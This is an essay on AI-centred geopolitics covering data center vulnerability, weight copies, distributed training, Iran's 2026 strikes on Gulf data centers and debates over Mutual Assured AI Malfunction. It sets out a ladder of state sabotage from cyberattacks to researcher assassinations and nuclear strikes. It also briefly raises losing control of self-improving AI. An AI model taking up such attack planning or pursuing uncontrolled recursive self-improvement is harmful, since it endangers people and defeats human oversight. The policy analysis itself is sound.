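Destroying a data center halts the training and inference there, because weights are useless without chips to run them. It doesn't affect copies of the weights elsewhere. Every data center that runs a model for customers needs its own copy, and several cloud companies offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can also keep copies on ordinary storage devices, which are small and easy to hide.

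Destroying most copies of an AI model achieves much less for an attacker than destroying most of a missile force. Suppose a model is stored in ten places and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each copy. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten. A victim left with one missile out of ten has lost nine-tenths of its force, but a developer left with one copy of the weights can make as many new ones as it likes.

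A model still in training is more exposed, since it may exist at only one site. Developers save partly trained versions as they go, and a version stored elsewhere limits the loss to the work done since then. Without such a copy, the developer has to repeat the whole run. Clancy and Naugle give training times for 13 notable models from 2025, with a median of 1,572 hours (about 65 days) and a maximum of 135 days. A developer that had just lost its largest site would also need to find other chips before repeating the run.

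### Staff, know-how and open models

Few people can design and train a frontier model, and Clancy and Naugle note that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A rival could identify many of them from their publications. But the leading companies know many of the same techniques, so losing one team would not force a country to start over.

Chipmaking know-how seems harder to replace. According to the forum post on Taiwan, much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in knowledge held by a small number of people, and China would be unlikely to recreate it even if it captured the island.

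Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give some idea of how quickly a developer could recover from losing everything except its chips. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Chan said in April 2026 that China's top models lagged behind the American frontier by "several months or more". *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China's models as on par with those of a group of advanced economies led by the G7. The two judgments are compatible if a lag of several months makes little difference to most users.

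An American developer that lost every copy of its best model could therefore start from an open model perhaps several months behind. China could lose even less, because people around the world already have copies of its open models.

Recovery would probably take longer than the lag, which measures how far behind Chinese companies are while their data centers are working. Some of these companies have trained models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. They would lose that shortcut if an attack took the strongest American models out of service. A developer without enough chips could download an open model but not run it for many users.

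### Training across several sites

Several data centers can train the same model together, which is called distributed training. Each center processes a different part of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The centers then combine their changes, update the weights and begin the next step.

Chips in the same building can exchange these changes quickly, but sites hundreds of kilometers apart may have to wait for each other. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each site must send two bytes per weight. Over a connection that carries a trillion bits a second, this takes 16 seconds. If each step's calculations also take 16 seconds and the chips sit idle during the exchange, training runs at half speed. If the sites exchange changes only once every 100 steps, they lose 1 percent of their time, but their versions of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model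 may learn less from each step.

Google said in its 2023 technical report on Gemini that it had trained the largest model across several data centers. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin so that they could work as a single system. Both companies own or lease very fast networks. In 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights across three continents over ordinary internet connections, which is harder. It reported that its chips were busy 83 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when it used only American sites. The model was tiny by frontier standards, so the result is weak evidence of how much efficiency a frontier run would lose if it were spread out in the same way.

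China is also connecting its data centers. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network that links 40 cities and started operating in December 2025. Its operators claim the network is 98 percent as efficient as a single data center, but Introl, which installs data center equipment, provides no independent test.

The main reason to spread training across several sites is that it allows larger runs. Clancy and Naugle cite an older Epoch forecast that a single site of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a training run of up to 3 × 10²⁹ calculations, while multiple sites totaling 2 to 45 gigawatts could support up to 2 × 10³⁰, almost seven times as many.

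Distributed training also makes a run less dependent on any one site. If four equal sites share a run and one goes out of service with 30 days of work left, the other three can finish in 40 days, provided they have the current weights and the software can continue without the fourth.

### Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran deliberately attacked two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third data center in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle report that the damage caused regional outages but do not say how long the outages or repairs lasted.

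About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among the companies whose operations in the Gulf it considered military targets. It then threatened to destroy a $30 billion data center in the Emirates that belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's building program. As of June it had not carried out the threat, perhaps because it feared the consequences, doubted an attack would succeed, or intended only to frighten investors. Epoch judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

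The attacks show that a government at war may treat commercial data centers as targets, and that damage at a few sites can interrupt service across a region. They are weak evidence about attacks between nuclear powers. Iran had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting the United States, so it had less to lose from provoking Washington than a state at peace would. The American companies' property it attacked was in the Emirates, which also has no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia would hit the home territory of a nuclear-armed state.

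There is also no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from training a more advanced AI model. An attacker with that goal would have to disable much more than a few cloud data centers.

### Whether the United States or China is more exposed

The United States has far more AI compute to lose than China. Epoch estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. American companies also publish so much about their sites that a rival could draw up a long list of targets without using spies. For example, Epoch took exact chip counts for Colossus 2 from a document that SpaceX filed for investors.

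The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because the data are incomplete and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty because their locations are not published. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there.

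But a large Chinese site may not be hard to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the construction of the Horinger data center in commercial satellite images. Epoch used the blurred blades of cooling fans, and in one case the cars parked outside, to tell that individual buildings were running. A government with its own satellites should be able to do better. Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2, so a Chinese site has to be larger and needs more cooling to do the same job.

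China is also building bigger sites. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at its Inner Mongolia data center, for inference rather than training. Based on Epoch's figures for the same chip at Horinger, these chips would provide about 5 percent of Colossus 2's compute.

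China's smaller total also makes each of its large sites more important. If 660,000 is a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million H100 equivalents, not much more than Colossus 2 has now. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, the Chinese one in Clancy and Naugle's list, had about 168,000, or 8 percent of that total. Colossus 2 probably has about 7 percent of American compute. By this rough measure, losing one very large site would hurt the two countries about equally, but China would take longer to replace the chips. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent compute abroad, according to Epoch AI, but Washington could end this in a crisis.

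Beijing also has more control over its companies than Washington does. It could keep new sites out of the news or order one company to give its chips to another. That control would help China recover from an attack, but might also lead it to concentrate its best chips in a single project. So far its AI industry doesn't look that concentrated. Chan describes several competing developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and says that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about racing to build a system that matches humans at most tasks.

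On this evidence, a rival can locate more of the United States' compute than of China's, but China would find lost chips harder to replace. Neither government can be sure how the other sees these vulnerabilities. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. American leaders who don't know where a third of China's chips are could easily imagine a hidden project that doesn't exist.

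## Deterrence by sabotage when only one AI project is exposed

A hidden project is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a government can't credibly threaten to sabotage work it can't find. When Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM in 2025, they wrote that it already described the position of the AI superpowers, since each could sabotage the other's projects fairly easily. If only one project is that easy to sabotage, much of their argument still holds, but the threat of sabotage restrains only the government whose project is exposed.

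### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja restated the argument in September 2025 in a reply to critics. They begin by arguing that if only one state had superintelligence, its AI scientists and engineers could invent weapons faster than anyone else, and it might learn how to destroy a rival without suffering nuclear retaliation. Rivals, they argue, couldn't trust a promise to use this power peacefully.

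The most likely route to such a lead is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own. A country that started one with a slight lead could quickly widen it. It could also lose control of the systems it was building, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

Other governments would therefore want to stop a recursion, and Hendrycks and Khoja think those governments could. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A rival could start with mild sabotage and do more damage if the project continued. A government that foresaw this would avoid a recursion or negotiate limits that each side could verify.

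| Step in the argument | What has to be exposed |
|---|---|
| A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals | Nothing |
| Rivals would notice the attempt in time | Both projects, to spying |
| Rivals would take large risks to avoid domination | Nothing |
| Sabotage would delay the project long enough to matter | Both projects, to attack |
| A government that expects sabotage holds back or negotiates | Both projects, to attack |

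If only one project is exposed, the second and fourth steps hold only for that project. The last step then fails for the less exposed side, which can keep racing and has little reason to negotiate.

The extreme case is a state with hardly any AI project to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Nobody could deter such a state by threatening its data centers.

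### How sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation

Nuclear retaliation would kill much of a country's population. Sabotaging an AI project takes away something its owner hoped to have, and a cyberattack might do this without killing anyone. Governments would find sabotage much less frightening than nuclear war, so they would probably be quicker to use it and more willing to risk having it used against them.

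Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it may as well race and hope that the sabotage fails. A government that refrains from a nuclear attack, by contrast, avoids having its cities destroyed in retaliation.

Let W be what a state gains by finishing first, and q the chance that sabotage stops it. Let X be the extra harm it suffers from sabotage compared with giving up voluntarily, including wasted money, damage to other businesses that use the same chips, and the danger of a wider war. The threat deters the state only if:

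X > W(1 − q)/q

X has to be more than a quarter of W if sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success, and more than four times W if the chance is 20 percent. By this measure the better-protected state is sixteen times as hard to deter, and threatening only its data centers would almost certainly not be enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Sabotage would slow the state down, and protecting its project would use up money that could have gone to research. If the state ignored every warning and fortified its data centers, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. This answer is reasonable for a project that starts out exposed, but weaker for one that is already hard to find or damage, because its owner needs to spend little more on protection and gives rivals no new evidence of its intentions by leaving the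 project as it is.

The second difference is that a threat of sabotage can stop working. A second-strike force deters for as long as it can survive an attack. But a state that won the AI race might use its new systems to defend its own data centers and cripple everyone else's. Its rivals would have to act before it succeeded, probably without knowing how close it was.

This makes sabotage a kind of preventive attack, which is most tempting when a large, rapid shift in power is near and an attack would delay it long enough. Superintelligence, as MAIM's supporters describe it, would shift power even further than a first nuclear weapon. It is much less clear that an attack would cause enough delay, since a developer that loses one data center may be able to move its work to others. An attack could also escalate to nuclear war, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

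The leading state could try to promise restraint. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers an unusual way to do this. The United States could write into the rules governing its AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would restrict itself this much.

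He also gives a reason for China to be less afraid. Even an early superintelligence might not be able to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, because a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Swarms of tiny drones might block some missile launchers but could leave dozens of warheads usable. If so, the loser of the race could still deter an attack that threatened its existence, and would have less reason to start a war to stop the winner from finishing.

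### An illustration with two unequal projects

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the argument works. A leader is 12 months from its goal and its rival, the laggard, is 20 months away. Each tries to sabotage the other once, and a successful attack delays the victim by 15 months. An attack has an 80 percent chance of success against an exposed project and a 20 percent chance against a less exposed one.

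If only the leader is exposed, it can expect to finish in 12 + 0.8 × 15 = 24 months, and the laggard in 20 + 0.2 × 15 = 23 months, which puts the laggard ahead. If only the laggard is exposed, the leader can expect to finish in 15 months and the laggard in 32, so the lead grows from 8 months to 17.

| Situation | Leader's expected time | Laggard's expected time | Chance that the laggard finishes first |
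|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 12 months | 20 months | 0% |
| Both exposed | 24 months | 32 months | 16% |
| Only the leader exposed | 24 months | 23 months | 64% |
| Only the laggard exposed | 15 months | 32 months | 4% |

The laggard finishes first only if its own attack succeeds and the leader's fails. When only the leader is exposed, this happens 64 percent of the time, although the average finishing times differ by just a month.

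When both projects are exposed, an exchange of sabotage delays each side by a year and leaves the average lead unchanged. This situation suits MAIM best because both governments would be better off agreeing to leave each other's projects alone.

An exposed leader has even more reason to want an agreement. It can expect sabotage to delay it by 12 months and its rival by only 3. It might slow down, or let inspectors in to show that it isn't attempting a recursion. The laggard would be foolish to accept a simple ban on sabotage, which would restore the leader's advantage. But it might accept a joint slowdown, because its own sabotage could fail or start a war.

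If only the laggard's project is exposed to sabotage, the threat of sabotage hardly restrains the leader, which could even sabotage the laggard to extend its lead. The laggard has only a 4 percent chance of finishing first. If it also believes that losing would put it at the leader's mercy, it may consider something more violent than sabotage, so a leader with a well-protected project could be less safe than it seems.

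In every version of the example, each side improves its position in the race by attacking, whatever the other does. If the two governments do not attack, it must be because they fear consequences outside the race, such as war.

The result also depends heavily on how long a successful attack delays a project. Suppose the delay is 5 months instead of 15, perhaps because the leader has copies of its model weights and can rent other chips. An exposed leader then expects to finish in 16 months and the laggard in 21. Even after a successful attack, the leader finishes in month 17, three months ahead of a laggard that has not been delayed. To overtake it, the laggard would need a second successful attack, this time against a defender that expected one. The laggard finishes first on average only if a successful attack causes a delay of more than about 13 months. A project whose location is public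 may therefore be harder to hold back than it appears if it can recover quickly.

### What each side can see

The example assumes that each government knows exactly how close the other is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they would know much less. A rival can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on algorithms and on how efficiently a model learns from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly surprised senior American officials by releasing R1, a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than American ones.

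AI could also progress too fast, or in too many companies at once, for intelligence agencies to follow. More aggressive spying might not help, because spies who can check whether a rival is close to superintelligence can also steal the means to build it first. The rival may well treat both the checking and the theft as hostile.

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for an AI project, and respond with sabotage. Arnold also worries that it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until China had an unbeatable lead.

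Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would be just as suspicious without MAIM, which at least recommends inspections and regular talks. This is a fair defense of the proposal, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work before the inspections exist. A government with a well-hidden project would also give up an advantage by agreeing to inspections.

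Arnold thinks China can, for now, spy on American AI projects more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones. American companies guard their secrets badly, and leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. China's frequent release of open models, which anyone can examine, partly offsets this advantage.

Being easy to watch may protect the United States from some attacks. If Chinese spies can establish that no American company is attempting a recursion, Beijing has no need to attack on suspicion. Washington would find it harder to get the same reassurance about China and, as with Iran's missing uranium, would have to rely more on guesses about what might be hidden.

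Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side attacks first because it expects the other to do so. This reasoning applies less well to AI projects than to missiles, because a first strike on missiles can destroy the weapons that would have hit the attacker. An attack on a data center leaves the rival's hackers, agents and missiles in place, so the attacker's own data centers are no safer. The spiral is more plausible if the rival would use the AI system in that data center to carry out its attack.

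### Where to draw the line

Deterrence also requires some idea of what would provoke an attack. MAIM's supporters propose a recursion as the line that no state may cross. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of disaster from advanced AI, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. That could be too little time for a rival to notice the recursion and decide what to do.

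Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that if it turned out to be faster, states could agree on an earlier line and enforce it with inspections. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a destructive enough cyberattack without saying how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

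In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney raise the more difficult problem that the United States could approach superintelligence in small steps, each too minor to justify an attack. AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear missile launch.

The record of India and Pakistan supports both sides of this dispute. Pakistan's thresholds for nuclear use are vague, and India has not invaded. But India's raids and air strikes grew larger from 2016 to 2025, and Pakistan never responded with nuclear weapons. A vague threat seems to deter a sudden large step better than a series of small steps, and companies normally develop AI in small steps.

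Sabotage has an advantage here because it also comes in small steps. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions in rising order of severity:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
2. sabotage that nobody can trace, such as paying criminals to cut cables
3. frequent assassinations of leading researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
5. small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
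6. nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would disable electronics across much of the United States

A rival could begin with the mildest attack and show that it was serious by persisting. This works much better against an exposed project. If the data centers are scattered or buried and the networks are secure, the milder attacks may fail, leaving only far more destructive ones, and a desperate rival may turn to those. For example, a high-altitude nuclear explosion doesn't require the attacker to know where the chips are, and Delaney thinks it could set AI development back by years. It would also wreck ordinary power supplies, and many people could die.

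### Whether the attacker would be deterred

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make mutual assured destruction work:

- a clear line, which is a nuclear attack
- a clear view of incoming missiles
- certainty about who fired them
- weapons that survive the first strike
- retaliation that gets through
- little chance of losing control of the weapons
- a shared understanding of all this

They think MAIM lacks the first three and the last, and that the other three are uncertain.

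Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. A state therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. The saboteur doesn't have to be identified either, since a developer that expects its training runs to fail has a reason to hold back regardless of who is responsible. They add that nuclear deterrence has worked even when its textbook conditions were poorly met. China's small and vulnerable arsenal is an example, although the evidence from 1969 suggests that Moscow feared the Chinese army more than the arsenal.

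The reply addresses most of the objections on the list, but not the one that Wildeford and Delaney call the biggest problem. A threat to sabotage a project is credible only if the saboteur isn't too afraid of the response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Firing a missile at a data center in the United States would be even more dangerous.

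An exposed AI project can therefore get some protection from its owner's nuclear weapons, much as China's older missiles protected its empty silos. This makes the United States and China very different from Iraq in 1981, which had no nuclear weapons. But the exposed side still has to worry about covert attacks, which nuclear weapons are less likely to deter. The United States could credibly threaten to retaliate for a missile strike on Texas, but it is hard to believe that it would start a nuclear war because malicious code had ruined a training run, particularly if it couldn't prove who wrote the code.

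Rehman and his colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", which could make it hard to justify to allies and at home. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is a form of self-defense. They expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

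For now, bombing a data center is not considered acceptable in peacetime, whereas training a large AI model is a normal business activity. This may be changing a little. According to The Intercept (2026), Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 were the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. But they happened during a war, so they did little to make such attacks acceptable in peacetime.

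### The chance of an attack and the option of following

Delaney assumes that the United States leads in AI and estimates about a 25 percent chance that China would stop it. This figure is the product of three estimates. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he sees a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war.

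The estimates are Delaney's personal judgments, and they aren't independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects Washington to fight back. They still help show how much the total depends on exposure. If American data centers were so well protected that the second probability fell to 20 percent, the total would fall to about 8 percent.

One of his reasons to expect no attack is that China may believe it can follow closely behind. If the United States stays only a few months ahead, or Chinese spies can keep stealing American model weights, China would never face an unbeatable lead and could avoid the dangers of sabotage. An attack might even hurt China, because Chinese developers can't copy a model that American companies haven't finished.

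In the illustration, an exposed leader was in danger because the laggard could attack it. That danger may be lower if the laggard can steal from it just as easily. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft of weights as arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft doesn't slow the leader down. If both sides' systems were hard to control, theft would also give the dangerous technology to a second government.

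With fewer chips, China might be unable to run a stolen model widely enough to keep up. Better American security could also end the thefts, perhaps just as a recursion was starting. A government that had relied on theft would then have to decide quickly whether to attack.

### A proposal to plan for strikes on China

Most of these authors imagine China sabotaging an American project. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considers the reverse. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. The study recommends that American officials rehearse deciding when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

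The study's lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked in the White House under President Obama. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that he discusses sabotage by agents or hackers and thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His last option is missiles and bombs. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but that this option would be the most dangerous. At an online event, he said agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

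CNAS says the study assumes AGI only for the sake of analysis, although TechRadar wrote that it treats AGI as inevitable. The study also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to find uses for it that were worth the cost. That weakens the case for a preventive strike, which makes sense only if the shift in power would be large. CNAS doubts that AGI is China's main goal, and describes the country's approach as a mix of aims that is still developing.

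In China, the Communist Party newspaper Global Times reacted furiously. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and pointed out that both countries are nuclear powers. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could call any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. It also stressed the think tank's close ties to American officials and suggested that the think tank's ideas could become policy.

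The newspaper editorial shows how a plan intended as a precaution can look like a threat, though it isn't a statement of what Beijing would do after an attack. If Chinese leaders take the idea seriously, they have a reason to hide and protect their data centers, which would make American sabotage less likely to work and American intelligence less reliable.

The United States would also have to expect attacks on its own data centers in return. It has far more computing capacity to lose than China, and Modern War Institute describes plans for even larger sites, including an eleven-gigawatt one in Texas. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on becoming more resilient rather than on winning the race or slowing it. This would appeal to an exposed leader, but a rival that relies on the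 threat of sabotage could see a more resilient American project as the start of a bid for dominance.

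## How the exposed side could protect its AI project

A government that buries or scatters its data centers may convince its rival that it is preparing a bid for dominance, but if it leaves them as they are, it has to trust the rival not to attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the possible responses into three strategies. A state can *protect and preempt*, so that an attack would probably fail; *threaten and respond*, so that an attack would bring the rival too much harm; or *reassure and reward*, so that the rival prefers to leave things as they are. The first two largely correspond to denial and punishment.

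Most of the means that exposed nuclear states used have a rough counterpart in AI:

| Strategy | Nuclear mechanism | AI counterpart | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Mobile missiles | Training that can move between sites | Attacks on many civilian data centers |
| Protect | Opacity and hidden weapons | Secret sites and stored copies of the weights | Suspicion and theft |
| Threaten | Artillery within range of Seoul | Retaliation against something other than AI | A dispute over AI that spreads to trade or power supplies |
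| Threaten | Pakistan's threat of first use | A nuclear threat to avenge a data center | A bluff that the rival decides to test |
| Threaten | Launch on warning | Rushed deployment of an unfinished system | An accident with a system nobody has fully tested |
| Reassure | Lists of nuclear sites, inspections and treaty limits | Inspections, shared benefits and limits on training | Help for a rival that wants targets or secrets |

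### Moving the work and storing copies

A developer with several linked data centers could shift a training run from one to another, even though the centers themselves can't move like mobile missiles. Mueller recommends this kind of redundancy, including sites in allied countries.

The developer might not need decoys. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are virtually indistinguishable, so an attacker looking at ten similar data centers may not know which one matters. It would have to guess or hit them all. This protects the training run but puts everyone else who uses those data centers at risk.

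Dispersal works less well against hackers than against missiles. A nuclear attacker gets one chance at a surprise disarming strike, but a hacker can keep trying. Mueller notes that denial won't deter an attacker who loses little by trying. If each cyberattack has a 5 percent chance of ruining a training run, 20 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Linked sites also share software, so the same malicious code could disrupt all of them.

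Stored copies of the weights are the cheapest protection, and a rival is unlikely to notice them. But unlike a hidden bomb core, a copy is just as useful to a thief as to its owner. If each copy has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one is about 10 percent with two copies and 40 percent with ten. A few encrypted copies in guarded vaults are probably safer than many on working servers. Copies don't replace lost chips, however, so a developer could keep every copy and still fall behind.

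Protection is also expensive, and a state has to pay for most of it in advance. An attacker can then choose whichever weak point remains. Mueller expects American companies to resist measures that slow their work, although he thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively.

The "preempt" half of the strategy is to destroy the rival's means of attack first. Mueller warns that this could start a major war. It would also be a poor defense against hackers, who can copy their tools as easily as a developer copies weights.

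### Whether hiding makes a rival assume the worst

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the collection's second chapter that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments can't tell how capable their rivals' systems are or what they mean to do with them. A government may then fear that waiting will leave it facing a stronger enemy. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She prefers fast, visible progress to slow progress in secret. By this reasoning, a hidden project is dangerous even if it is well protected, because it prolongs the uncertainty. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the uncertainty could last a long time.

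The case for visibility is stronger than the case for speed. Kreps assumes that governments can observe test results and the scale of training, which a hidden project would conceal. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, considers speed dangerous because companies in a hurry neglect safety. The early Cold War partly supports Kreps. American officers lost interest in preventive war as they learned more about the Soviet arsenal, but better information would not have settled the superpowers' quarrels over Berlin and Korea.

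A hidden site causes less suspicion when more innocent projects also hide. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a project is attempting an intelligence recursion, then learns that the project has moved to a secret site. If 90 percent of projects attempting a recursion would hide, but only 20 percent of the others would, the rival's estimate should rise to 33 percent. If 80 percent of the others would also hide, it should rise only to 11 percent. Protection is therefore least alarming when it is routine and starts early, for example as a precaution against drones after Iran's attacks in the Gulf. A sudden move underground just as a company announces a breakthrough would be much more alarming.

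Hiding can still discourage an attack if it makes success unlikely enough. In the first case, the rival's suspicion more than triples, so hiding makes the project safer only if it cuts an attack's chance of success enough to compensate, for example from 80 percent at the open site to less than 24 percent at the hidden one.

Mueller thinks most protective measures shouldn't frighten a rival, because they add little offensive power. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against conspicuous hardening. Mueller is right if the rival fears being bombed or hacked. But a rival that fears the AI system itself would see a hardened data center as a sign that it can no longer stop the project. The least provocative protection is probably spare capacity that a company would want anyway in case of power cuts or fires.

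### Retaliation outside AI

If the exposed state leads the AI race, it gains little by threatening to damage its rival's AI project in return. The rival might gladly accept that damage in exchange for damaging the leader's project, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. The leader has to threaten something else the rival values, much as North Korea threatens Seoul.

The United States and China can easily make trade threats against each other, because each depends on the other's exports. In November 2026, after Washington tightened its chip restrictions, Beijing threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* also reports that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month. Such threats are believable because governments carry them out in peacetime,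 but they may be far too small to restrain a government that expects its rival to dominate it.

Deniable attacks are harder to deter. Suppose sabotage is worth 10 units to the attacker, and the victim would retaliate half the time if it knew who was responsible. After an open missile strike, the victim knows who did it, so a threat of more than 20 units of harm is enough. If the victim has only a 30 percent chance of identifying a hacker, it has to threaten more than 67 units. The victim therefore has to make a harsher threat when its evidence is weaker, and few attackers would expect it to carry out such a threat on a guess.

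Better methods of tracing attacks would help, and Mueller considers them worth having under any strategy. If the chance of identifying the hacker rose to 60 percent, a threat of just over 33 units would be enough. He also notes that attacks subtle enough to conceal may do less damage, which gives the attacker less reason to launch them.

### Fearon on AGI and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the strongest non-AI threat, if they still deter. James Fearon, whose model of preventive war appeared earlier, argues in his chapter of the collection that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. He uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from today's models to superintelligence.

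Fearon starts from Thomas Schelling's point that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. So even if AGI made a country enormously rich, it couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival unless AGI also gave it a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense.

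A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be 37 percent. The defender could use decoys to counter any backups the attacker added.

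Fearon doubts that hacking the enemy's command systems would be easier, because states can disconnect them more thoroughly from outside networks. An attacker that did get in would disable the systems only temporarily, so it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Fearon is even more skeptical about a perfect defense. A state facing such a defense could use missiles that change course unpredictably, release underwater drones near ports, or hide small nuclear bombs in the enemy's country in advance. Smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs past border controls. He admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could control people's minds, but in that case nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems.

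Fearon's conclusion applies to states with well-protected nuclear forces. In the CSIS simulation, much of China's force would not survive a surprise attack today. He expects a threatened state to improve its forces, and accepts that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

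### Whether anyone would start a nuclear war over a data center

Fearon's argument applies better to protecting the country than to protecting the data center. Like Schelling, he treats a crisis between nuclear powers as a contest in risk-taking whose outcome depends heavily on how much each side cares about the dispute.

The exposed side gains no clear advantage whether or not Fearon is right. If he is right, AGI can't threaten the survival of a well-armed nuclear state, so losing an AI project can't either, and a threat to start a nuclear war over the project would be hard to believe. If he is wrong, the threat becomes more believable, but the rival also has much more reason to attack.

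The threat of nuclear retaliation is most plausible against a very large attack. Crippling the American AI industry by force would take many strikes on American soil, and Mueller thinks the American arsenal may do much to deter them. A limited or ambiguous attack below some level would carry little risk of nuclear retaliation, but neither side can be sure in advance where that level is.

An exposed state could threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a conflict, as Pakistan does. But Pakistan could lose a war to India's army, whereas the United States and China would both survive the loss of a data center. Pakistan's threat also didn't prevent limited Indian strikes.

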